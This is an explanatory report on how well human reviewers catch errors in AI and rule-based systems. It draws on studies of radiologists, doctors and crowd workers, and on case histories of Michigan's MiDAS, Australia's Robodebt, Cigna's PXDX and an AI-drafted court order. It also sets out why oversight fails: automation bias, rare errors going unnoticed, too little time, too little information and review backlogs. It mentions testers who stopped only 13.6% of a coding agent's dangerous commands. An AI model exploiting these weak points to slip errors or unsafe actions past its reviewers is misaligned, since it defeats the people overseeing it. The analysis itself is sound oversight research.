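Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first 10 suggested ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got 19.8% right, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

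These figures are close to catch rates, since a reader could give the correct rating only by rejecting the wrong suggestion. They don't show how much the AI lowered accuracy, because the 80% is accuracy with correct advice rather than with no advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying them directly to practice, because the study used a simulated AI.

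A smaller experiment isolates the harm more clearly. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI. Where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of scans as unremarkable without AI and 23.3% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each group gave only 30 such ratings per condition, so this is weak evidence that experts are unaffected, especially since the experts in the mammography experiment were affected.

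Doctors also miss errors in text. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the replies contained errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. A summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors did not adequately address each error, a catch rate of 25% to 35%. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

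How many errors reviewers catch depends heavily on the size and type of the error. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who checked a language model's ratings of teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the planted errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers modelled the errors on real mistakes made by language models. Workers caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they could not recognise without applying the definitions in the instructions.

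| Reviewers and errors | Catch rate | Errors that take effect fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, wrong mammogram ratings | 20% to 46% | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| Doctors, faulty replies to patients | 25% to 35% | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Experts, wrong ratings of teaching videos | 44% | 1.8 |
| Online workers, misread or misplaced figures | 77% to 82% | 4.3 to 5.6 |
| Online workers, misapplied definitions | 31% | 1.4 |

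Anthropic's paid testers, who stopped 13.6% of a coding agent's dangerous commands, did worse than any of these groups.

### Is a person with a model better than the model alone?

Reviewers can also introduce errors by rejecting correct outputs. Suppose a model is wrong in 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and its reviewers perform like the experts in *EduPanel*. They would catch 22 errors and object to 95 correct decisions. If every objection reversed the decision, errors would rise from 50 to 123. Review of this quality would improve accuracy only if the model were wrong more than about 19% of the time. The bank or hospital can avoid this by rechecking a decision when a reviewer objects instead of automatically reversing it.

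*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI, and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (measured by Hedges' *g*), but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

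Generative AI has not changed this pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 newer papers and again found that people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second result rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

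*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that shows how much of a model's advantage can be lost when doctors work with it. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, and half of the doctors used a language model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

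This evidence doesn't prove that an organisation should remove its reviewers, because the meta-analyses measure average performance. A reviewer who slightly lowers the average may still stop an error that would have killed someone. But an organisation that keeps a reviewer for that reason needs to know how often the reviewer catches such errors.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can make a reviewer follow wrong advice or overlook a problem that the software didn't flag. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy below what they achieved unaided. People also defer more when an output is harder to verify. AI explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer. According to the research summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations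 reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task from scratch.

Reviewers can also miss errors because they stop paying attention, which is a different problem from checking an output and being persuaded by it. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that drivers who did other tasks while the car drove itself knew less about their surroundings than those driving manually. Better models may make attention harder to maintain. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

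A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments examined how people perform when automation fails and they have to take over. The more a system automated, the better overall performance tended to be while it worked (rank correlation 0.51) and the worse people tended to do after it failed (−0.34). The trade-off was much stronger in experiments that compared software that analyses information with software that also chooses an action (0.68 and −0.90), though the −0.90 comes from only two experiments.

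Taking over from a system that has obviously failed is also easier in one way than reviewing its outputs, because nobody has to notice that something is wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments predict performance in complex workplaces at all, since they share Perrow's view that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. The effect would plausibly be in the same direction in a control room, but its size may differ.

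Loss of skill develops over months or years, so short experiments can't detect it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, giving them more time or a better display would not fully restore their ability to catch the AI's errors.

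Reviewers may also see only what the model shows them, as when the bank's staff review only flagged payments. Even within a single document, omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the clinician has to notice something that isn't there, according to *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes. The experts in *EduPanel* also caught a smaller share of false negatives (40%) than of false positives (51%).

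People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and about 30% when 1% did. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

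Experts also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists missed 12% of cancers in a set where cancer was common and 30% of the same cancers in ordinary clinical reading, where it was rare.

People miss rare targets partly because they stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, as *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* explains. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses and that misses fell when people could correct themselves. But haste is only part of the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tested, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only bursts of common targets with feedback helped, and they also increased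 false alarms.

Adding reviewers can make error detection worse. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. A majority vote did worse than one student, because most students were wrong about a typical cancerous cell. Stopping an output whenever any reviewer objects would avoid this. Under that rule, two students who erred independently would together miss 26% of the cancerous cells, but they would also raise more false alarms.

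The effect may not be as strong when people check text from a model. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all correct or all incorrect, and this did not affect how many errors people caught afterwards. But three suggestions is a very short run, and four of the next seven were wrong, so participants had much less reason to stop looking than a clerk who sees one error a month.

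### What if the model makes a tenth as many errors?

When a model improves, its remaining errors can be harder for reviewers to catch, which offsets some of the improvement. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 outputs and reviewers catch 95% of them, so 50 take effect. Its replacement makes only 100 errors in the same number of outputs. If reviewers still catch 95%, five take effect, but if they catch 70%, 30 do. If they catch less than 50%, more errors take effect than with the old model.

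The new catch rate at which a tenfold improvement brings no benefit is 1 − 10 × (1 − old catch rate):

| Catch rate with the old model | Errors that took effect | Catch rate at which the new model lets through as many |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 90% |
| 95% | 50 | 50% |
| 90% | 100 | 0% |
| 80% | 200 | None, since at most 100 can take effect |

Organisations with excellent reviewers therefore have the most to lose. If reviewers were catching 90% of errors or fewer, a tenfold better model can't increase the number of uncaught errors, but it may reduce them much less than expected. If the catch rate fell from 93% to 70%, as it did for the tools in Wolfe's pictures, a tenfold better model would reduce uncaught errors by about 57%. With the figures from the baggage game, it would reduce them by just 9%. Neither experiment made targets exactly ten times rarer, so these figures are only illustrations.

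The calculation also assumes that the number of outputs stays the same. If the organisation uses the better model for ten times as many decisions, the total number of errors is the same as before, and the reviewers may catch fewer of them.

### How much credit does an alarm operator get?

Engineers at chemical plants already have to estimate how often a person will prevent an accident. Suppose a tank would overflow once in ten years without intervention, and an alarm tells an operator to close a valve. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the UK's workplace safety regulator, estimates that operators typically fail one in every ten times they need to act, and one in a hundred at best. At the typical rate, the tank would overflow once in 100 years instead of once in ten.

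That is also the usual limit under IEC 61511, the process industries' standard for instrumented safety systems. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an alarm that reduces risk by a factor of up to ten as a low-integrity safety function. If a company claims a larger reduction, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment together count as a full safety instrumented system and must meet the standard's stricter requirements. IEC (2003), the international standards body's own guidance, sets almost the same limit for instrumented systems in general, allowing a risk reduction factor of less than ten without full compliance.

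Even the tenfold credit comes with conditions:

- The function must include everything from the sensor and alarm to the equipment that carries out the operator's response.
- The company must manage the alarm more strictly than ordinary alarms, with additional documentation, training, maintenance and testing.
- The alarm must be independent of whatever caused the danger. If one faulty level sensor both overfills the tank and keeps the alarm silent, the operator deserves no credit.
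- The operator must be able to respond in time. The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, an article for practitioners, adds that a company should usually credit only one alarm per event, because a second one would depend on the same operator and display.

*Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* reports that some engineers credit operators with no risk reduction, while others credit them with more than a tenfold reduction. HSE's guidance on alarms doesn't establish how reliable a particular operator is.

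A tenfold reduction is equivalent to a 90% catch rate, which none of the reviewers in the experiments achieved. Their job was also harder in one respect, because an operator responding to an alarm already knows that something is wrong and has been trained in what to do, while a reviewer must first find out which output is wrong. A company that assumes, without measuring, that its reviewers catch 90% of a model's errors is therefore giving them more credit than most process engineers would.

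### When does review work?

The best-known evidence in favour of human review comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there see a software-generated risk score when deciding whether to send a social worker to a family. For a time, the software miscalculated some of its inputs and displayed wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that screeners were good at identifying families whose displayed score was too low, and were more likely to send someone to them. Screeners often resisted wrong scores even when overriding the software required a supervisor's approval.

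Social workers' later decisions suggest the screeners were right to do so. When social workers visited families whose displayed score of 11 to 15 should have been higher, they opened a case for more than half. They opened a new case for 21% of all investigated calls after the software was introduced, up from 18% before.

Access to separate information is a likely reason for the screeners' success. They could look up the correct history in other data systems and had the autonomy to act on it, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. Separate information may also help explain why human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, as reported in *For the record*. Someone who heard the conversation can check the note against their memory of it. Experiments also show that people rely less on AI when they decide before seeing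 its answer, which reduces over-reliance, according to the summary in *Trusting the Tool*.

The evidence on authority is weaker. A reviewer who can't change an outcome can't catch an error, but the hotline study didn't compare screeners who had more discretion with those who had less, so it can't separate the effect of authority from that of better information.

Giving reviewers more time does not reliably make them more accurate. Beck and colleagues found that people who took longer over the whole task let fewer errors through but also rejected more correct suggestions. The overall correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. Reviewers need enough time to consult other evidence, but spending longer looking at the same screen may not help much.

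Feedback and planted test errors are the remedies for the low-prevalence effect with the strongest experimental support. Epping and colleagues tested them with 290 people on a medical labelling app. A third of the images had known answers, and people received immediate feedback on those. Of the other images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When the researchers raised the share of known images showing cancerous cells from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but also raised more false alarms.

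The researchers also asked people for a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. When 20% of the known images showed cancerous cells, simple votes by nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Combining nine people's probabilities and using the known images to correct for systematic underestimates reduced misses to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%.

Every participant received known images with feedback, so the experiment shows that planting more positives helps, but not whether planting any is better than planting none. The participants were also labelling cells rather than checking a model's outputs. Even so, a company could easily try the method by mixing known errors into the review queue and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed.

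In Beck's experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. Requiring workers to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion made them accept more wrong suggestions, presumably because accepting was less work. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts but also rejected more correct suggestions.

Planting errors also lets a company measure its reviewers' catch rate, which it can't calculate from ordinary review records. But the measured rate can be too high. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and they make errors more common, which keeps reviewers alert. A catch rate measured while one output in 20 contains a planted error may fall if the company stops planting them.

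## Where did human review exist on paper and fail?

In the best-documented failures, an organisation removed its staff from the decision, gave them about a second for each case, or had them apply the same rules as the computer. A review is *nominal* when the reviewer is present but lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. Three of the four cases below involved simple rule-based software rather than machine learning, but they still matter for AI because a doctor with one second per case can't check a neural network's decision any better than one based on a list of codes.

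### Michigan treated silence as fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared the wages employers had paid with what claimants had reported, and sent a questionnaire when the two disagreed. In its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system followed *logic trees*, fixed branching rules that the agency had supplied.

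The program could not distinguish a lie from a mistake. If a claimant didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, its rules produced a finding of intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even when the claimant indicated that the mistake was unintentional.

A fraud finding ended any current benefits and added a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. Unless the claimant appealed within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and later intercepted tax refunds. If that didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from the claimant's wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, who later sued, owed $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380 because she hadn't answered a questionnaire. The agency had posted the questionnaire to her online account ten months after her benefits ended, when she was no longer reading all its messages.

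Many findings had no human check, and MiDAS usually issued these at night. Staff could also make findings, but they used the same logic trees. It was sometimes unclear afterwards whether a person or MiDAS had made a finding. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk. But the log had the word "batch", which marked an automatic step, beside changes made within seconds of each other between 8 pm and 1 am.

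The best-known error rate for MiDAS is 93%, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that December. Michigan Building Trades (2017) gives the counts behind it: the state had re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 findings, and 20,965 were not fraud. Dale (2023), the agency's director, was still quoting 93% seven years later. But that review was partial. The full results are in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers every finding from the period that nobody had appealed:

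| Review | Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial, 2016 | Computer only | 22,427 | 93% |
| Complete, 2017 | Computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
| Complete, 2017 | Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The computer-only findings in the complete review amount to about 60 a day. The state gave no time per case for the investigators.

The error rate was about half as high when investigators reviewed the flags, but they may have stopped well over half of the errors. If 850 of 1,000 flags were wrong and investigators upheld all 150 real frauds, they must have stopped about 730 of the errors (86%) for 44% of the resulting findings to be wrong. But the state didn't report how many flags investigators dropped, and the cases it referred to them may have been different from the start. Where staff merely applied the logic trees, they would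 have caught almost no errors.

Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that 72% of reversals in cases with staff involvement concerned wages that the agency had averaged over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman is unemployed for eight weeks, then earns $6,500 in the last five weeks of the quarter. Averaging gives her $500 in each of the 13 weeks, so she appears to have hidden her wages for eight of them. An investigator could see the mistake only with a weekly breakdown from the employer, which the agency often struggled to get.

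Most people whose fraud findings the state reversed had still been overpaid, but they hadn't intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was therefore better at detecting overpayments than an 85% error rate suggests. It was weak at determining intent, and a finding of intent carried the largest penalty.

People inside the agency noticed the problem first. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed its policy group, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded", according to the same court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021). Around August 2015, staff told the director that the system was finding fraud too often, and she switched off automatic findings. In November, the US Department of Labor formally concluded that the automatic findings violated federal regulations. Metro Times, a Detroit weekly, reported that the agency re-examined most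 of about 8,500 fraud cases from the appeals system and confirmed only 8% of those it re-examined. Claimants waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

### Australia turned a screening rule into a debt

Australia's Department of Human Services also averaged wages, but over a whole year. Welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office held annual figures. According to Information Age, the department divided a person's annual income by 26 and compared the average with each fortnightly report. If the average was higher, the system treated the person as having under-reported and been overpaid.

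Suppose a student has no income for the 13 fortnights she is on benefits, then takes a job and earns $26,000 in the other half of the year. Averaging her income over the whole year gives $1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden $13,000 while on benefits. Students were especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, according to an article in The Conversation by someone who wrote an expert report on averaging.

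The department had matched its records against tax data for years without causing this problem on the same scale. According to the Royal Commission's overview, which barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces, a discrepancy used to trigger a manual review of selected files. Staff could then look for payslips or call the employer. The scheme later known as Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and gained an online platform in September 2016. Under this scheme, a discrepancy could become a debt without that manual review.

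The recipient could correct the figures but had to supply the evidence. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA, notes that the scheme covered overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people needed payslips more than five years old. The department could deduct the debt from current benefits, take it from tax refunds or pass it to debt collectors.

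The software was as simple as Michigan's. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission describing it as "a system of business rules" that was "extremely rigid". Australian media reported in early 2017 that the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many cases as its staff had previously handled in a year. Where a debt rested only on averaging, no staff member worked out what the person had actually earned each fortnight.

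Robodebt has no single error rate. Mortgage Business reports that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, and The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered over $750 million from 381,000 of them. Every debt based only on averaging was legally invalid, which would make the error rate for those debts 100%. Some of these people had probably been overpaid, but averaging couldn't show which ones or by how much.

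Tribunals found the fault in Robodebt long before the government accepted it, but each decision helped only the person who had appealed. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions struck down income averaging while the scheme continued. The department stopped raising debts from averaging alone in November 2019, the year the scheme was ruled unlawful, and agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

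*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) concluded that the department's use of income averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. The Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, a harm that refunding the debts could not reverse.

### Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches

Cigna is a large US health insurer. Its PXDX system, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, checks a test or treatment against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it medically necessary. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the system marks the claim for denial, and a doctor employed by Cigna signs off. The patient has already had the test or treatment, so a denial means Cigna won't pay for it.

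ProPublica (2023), working with The Capitol Forum, found from internal records that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000. Former employees described signing batches without opening patient files, and one said it took ten seconds to submit 50. For comparison, Cigna's internal dashboards allowed four minutes for a prior authorisation, a decision made before treatment on whether to cover it, according to a later ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a doctors' organisation.

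Cigna disputes much of this. In a public statement, it describes PXDX as simple sorting technology that uses no algorithms, AI or machine learning. Cigna says the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it screens, and that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. It adds that most patients face no extra cost, since providers in its network shouldn't bill them. PXDX is an algorithm in the ordinary sense because it follows a fixed procedure, but Cigna is right that it isn't a learned model.

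In a joint court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. The plaintiffs, who are Cigna customers, call the review "superficial rubber-stamping" in the same filing. They allege that Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

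That order, from March 2025, dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits but let some plaintiffs continue with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. It didn't decide whether Cigna's reviews were lawful. Two named plaintiffs remained in August 2026, when both sides proposed a timetable in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under that timetable, arguments over whether the two can represent a wider class would run until March 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

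Nobody has published an error rate for PXDX denials. A former executive who helped create the system told ProPublica that it only identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. If he is correct, the matches could be accurate under the policy even though nobody reviewed them properly. The most detailed individual case is evidence against his account. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary.

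Successful appeals can't fill the gap, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A lawsuit against another insurer, UnitedHealth, concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. Online posts claim that the algorithm has a 90% error rate, but the complaint bases that figure on denials reversed on appeal, so it doesn't measure how often denials overall were wrong. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the case has survived a major challenge and forced the company to hand over internal information. The allegations remain unproven.

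### A court order that skipped its own review

On 20 July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, signed a temporary order that had been drafted with a language model. The order blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education, but it named plaintiffs who weren't in the case and quoted words that weren't in the law. Lawyers for the state pointed out the errors within days, and Wingate replaced the order.

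In a letter that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, the judge told the federal courts' administrative office that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. An early draft had gone onto the court's docket without the several reviews, including a citation check, that the chambers normally gave every draft. A second federal judge, Julien Neals of New Jersey, had withdrawn a ruling the same month after lawyers noticed invented quotations, which he traced to an intern's use of ChatGPT.

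The Mississippi case involved one document, so it has no error rate to compare with the others. It also did less damage, because the corrected order still blocked the law and the lawyers who found the mistakes had the case file, legal training and a strong reason to read closely. A Michigan claimant with an unexplained fraud notice may have had as strong a reason, but lacked the case file and the training.

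### Five ways for review to fail

The failures have five main causes, and most of the cases combine several:

| Cause | MiDAS | Robodebt | Cigna PXDX | Mississippi order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review removed | Yes, for computer-only findings | Yes | No | Yes, by mistake |
| No time | Not known | No review to time | Yes, on ProPublica's figures | Not known |
| No separate information | Yes, where staff used the logic trees | Yes | Yes, if doctors saw only the claim | No, the file was available |
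| No authority | Yes, among collection staff | Not known | No sign of it | No |
| Burden moved to the person affected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, to the other side's lawyers |

Fixing one cause of failed review can leave another in place. If Cigna gave its doctors four minutes per claim but showed them only the codes and the policy, they would just repeat a comparison that software does well in an instant. They would need the patient's medical record to find an error like the one in van Terheyden's case.

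In Michigan, human review failed for lack of authority at a stage when people could still have prevented much of the harm. Debra Singleton, who led the unit that collected overpayments, testified that she had no power to stop collection. Her staff could do nothing for people who called to question the fraud finding itself, and told them to hang up and call customer service, even though these callers were the people most likely to know that a finding was wrong.

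In all four cases, the burden of correcting errors moved to someone else. The harm came from treating a missing answer as proof, not from asking the person affected. A claimant often knows things that an agency doesn't. In 15% of the Michigan reversals in the 2017 progress report, staff reversed the finding after contacting the claimant and learning something new.

An organisation that relies on appeals also learns very little about its errors. People appealed about 7% of Michigan's fraud findings (4,955 of 67,739). When the state reviewed the rest, it reversed about 44,000, or 70%, so the lack of an appeal did not mean a finding was right. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial, so it would probably learn even less from appeals.

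### What would have prevented most of the harm?

The obvious remedies are a more accurate model, a less direct link between the output and its effect, and better review. They would have worked very differently in the four cases.

A more accurate comparison of wages would have spared some people in Michigan, especially those whose quarterly pay the agency had averaged. But most of the people whose findings the state reversed had been overpaid, so they would have been flagged even with perfect wage data. They were falsely accused of fraud because a rule treated failure to answer a questionnaire as a sign of intent. No model can reliably infer intent from that, since a fraudster and someone who has moved house may both fail to reply.

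Robodebt used annual income totals to work out fortnightly incomes, but an annual total doesn't show when the money was earned. A student who earned $26,000 in half a year and a shop assistant who earned the same amount evenly over the whole year look identical in that data. A neural network trained on millions of tax records could guess which pattern was more likely, but some of its guesses would still be wrong, and each wrong guess would become a debt. The department needed payslips or weekly data from employers.

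A better language model would probably have made fewer errors in the Mississippi order. At Cigna, if the list itself was too narrow, more accurate matching wouldn't have helped a patient whose doctor entered the right code.

Looser coupling between income discrepancies and debts would have prevented most of the harm from Robodebt. The best evidence is the department's own earlier practice of using discrepancies to select files for staff to review. The poor inference mattered much less then, because someone looked for the real income before raising a debt. A false discrepancy might take up an hour of staff time rather than lead to a demand for thousands of dollars.

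Delay alone would not have been enough to protect people in Michigan. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), a federal appeals court ruled that two supervisors were immune from the remaining plaintiffs' claims, partly because these plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal, and lost money only months or years after the findings. Measured by time, the coupling between finding and action was loose, but nobody used the delay to check the findings. The agency's letters to Mendyk came back as undeliverable while it collected almost $6,000 from her.

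It would have helped more if the agency had not penalized claimants for silence until an investigator reached them. A claimant who missed a message would then have kept her money while the agency waited for any repayment. Some real fraudsters would have gained time by staying silent. That drawback is modest compared with some 34,000 wrong findings made by computer alone, though the agency would also have recovered some overpayments later or not at all.

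Better review would have helped in Michigan too, but only under a different rule. CSG, a consultant on the project, had suggested that MiDAS recommend decisions to an examiner, who would need a manager's approval to reject a recommendation, including a finding of fraud, but not to accept one. Call screeners at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline often overrode wrong scores under a similar requirement, but they had other records to consult. Michigan's examiners would have needed to contact claimants and employers, as the agency required after August 2015.

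The errors in the Mississippi order would have taken the least effort to prevent. Looking up each quotation would have exposed the invented words, and a rule requiring that check before docketing would have stopped the unreviewed draft. Wingate told the administrative office that a second clerk would now review every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached, which are useful because they don't come from the model.

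| Case | More accurate model | Looser coupling | Better review |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | No, because it couldn't establish intent | Yes, if silence led to no penalty | Yes, if staff contacted claimants |
| Robodebt | No, not with annual data | Yes | Yes, with payslips |
| Cigna PXDX | Not known | Yes, for patients wrongly denied | Possibly, with medical records |
| Mississippi order | Probably | Yes | Yes |

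Cigna's case is the hardest because proper review might cost more than the claims are worth. At four minutes each, 300,000 denials would take 20,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for nearly 60 doctors. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial normally could cost a few hundred dollars. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to save $2.4 million a year by denying 17,800 claims, or about $135 per claim.

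Cigna could have kept paying for the test. It could also have paid each claim first, had doctors check a sample of the unusual ones against the medical record, and then challenged providers who often billed for unnecessary tests. Either way, Cigna would have paid the small claims it was unsure about. Cigna argues that its savings go to employers and other clients and help control premiums, so some of that cost would probably have reached its customers. But it would have been spread across all of them, whereas under PXDX a patient with a valid claim could be billed for the whole test.

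## What happens when there are more outputs than reviewers can check?

When a model produces more outputs than people can check, some must wait, get a rushed review or go out unreviewed, unless the organisation hires more reviewers or automates less. Suppose a company's model reads 1,000 invoices a day and schedules the payments, and a proper review of each takes five minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 83 hours a day, which is more than ten people could do in eight-hour shifts. Two reviewers could spend about 58 seconds on each invoice, or review 192 properly and leave the other 808 unreviewed.

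### Queues grow before reviewers are fully busy

A team with enough total hours to check every output can still fall far behind, because work arrives unevenly. Reviewers can't use idle time from a quiet morning on a busy afternoon, so a backlog shrinks only as fast as their spare capacity allows. A reviewer who needs five minutes per invoice can handle 12 an hour. If six arrive in an average hour, she clears a backlog of 12 in about two hours. If 10.8 arrive, she needs about ten hours, and another burst will probably arrive before she finishes.

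In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, invoices arrive at random and review times vary widely. The average wait is then the review time × load ÷ (1 − load), where load is the share of the reviewer's time that incoming work takes up:

| Load | Average wait before a five-minute review |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| 99% | 8 hours 15 minutes |

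Waits are shorter if several reviewers share one queue or if every review takes about the same time, but they still rise steeply near full load. Above 100% load, the queue keeps growing. The company's two reviewers would fall another 808 invoices behind every day.

Delaying outputs is safest when nothing is urgent, but a bank can't wait eight hours to block a fraudulent payment. If outputs are released without review, reviewers catch none of the errors in them, but everyone knows they weren't checked. Hurried approval is harder to detect from a log. Automating less, for instance by letting the model handle only regular suppliers, avoids all three problems but gives up some of the savings.

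### Software flaws that wait for people

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, uses AI models to find security flaws in software. Anthropic reports some of these flaws to the maintainers of open-source code. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described human validation as the bottleneck, with over 29,000 possible flaws found and about 6,000 manually reviewed. By 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for tracking its reports showed 37,966 possible flaws, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376.

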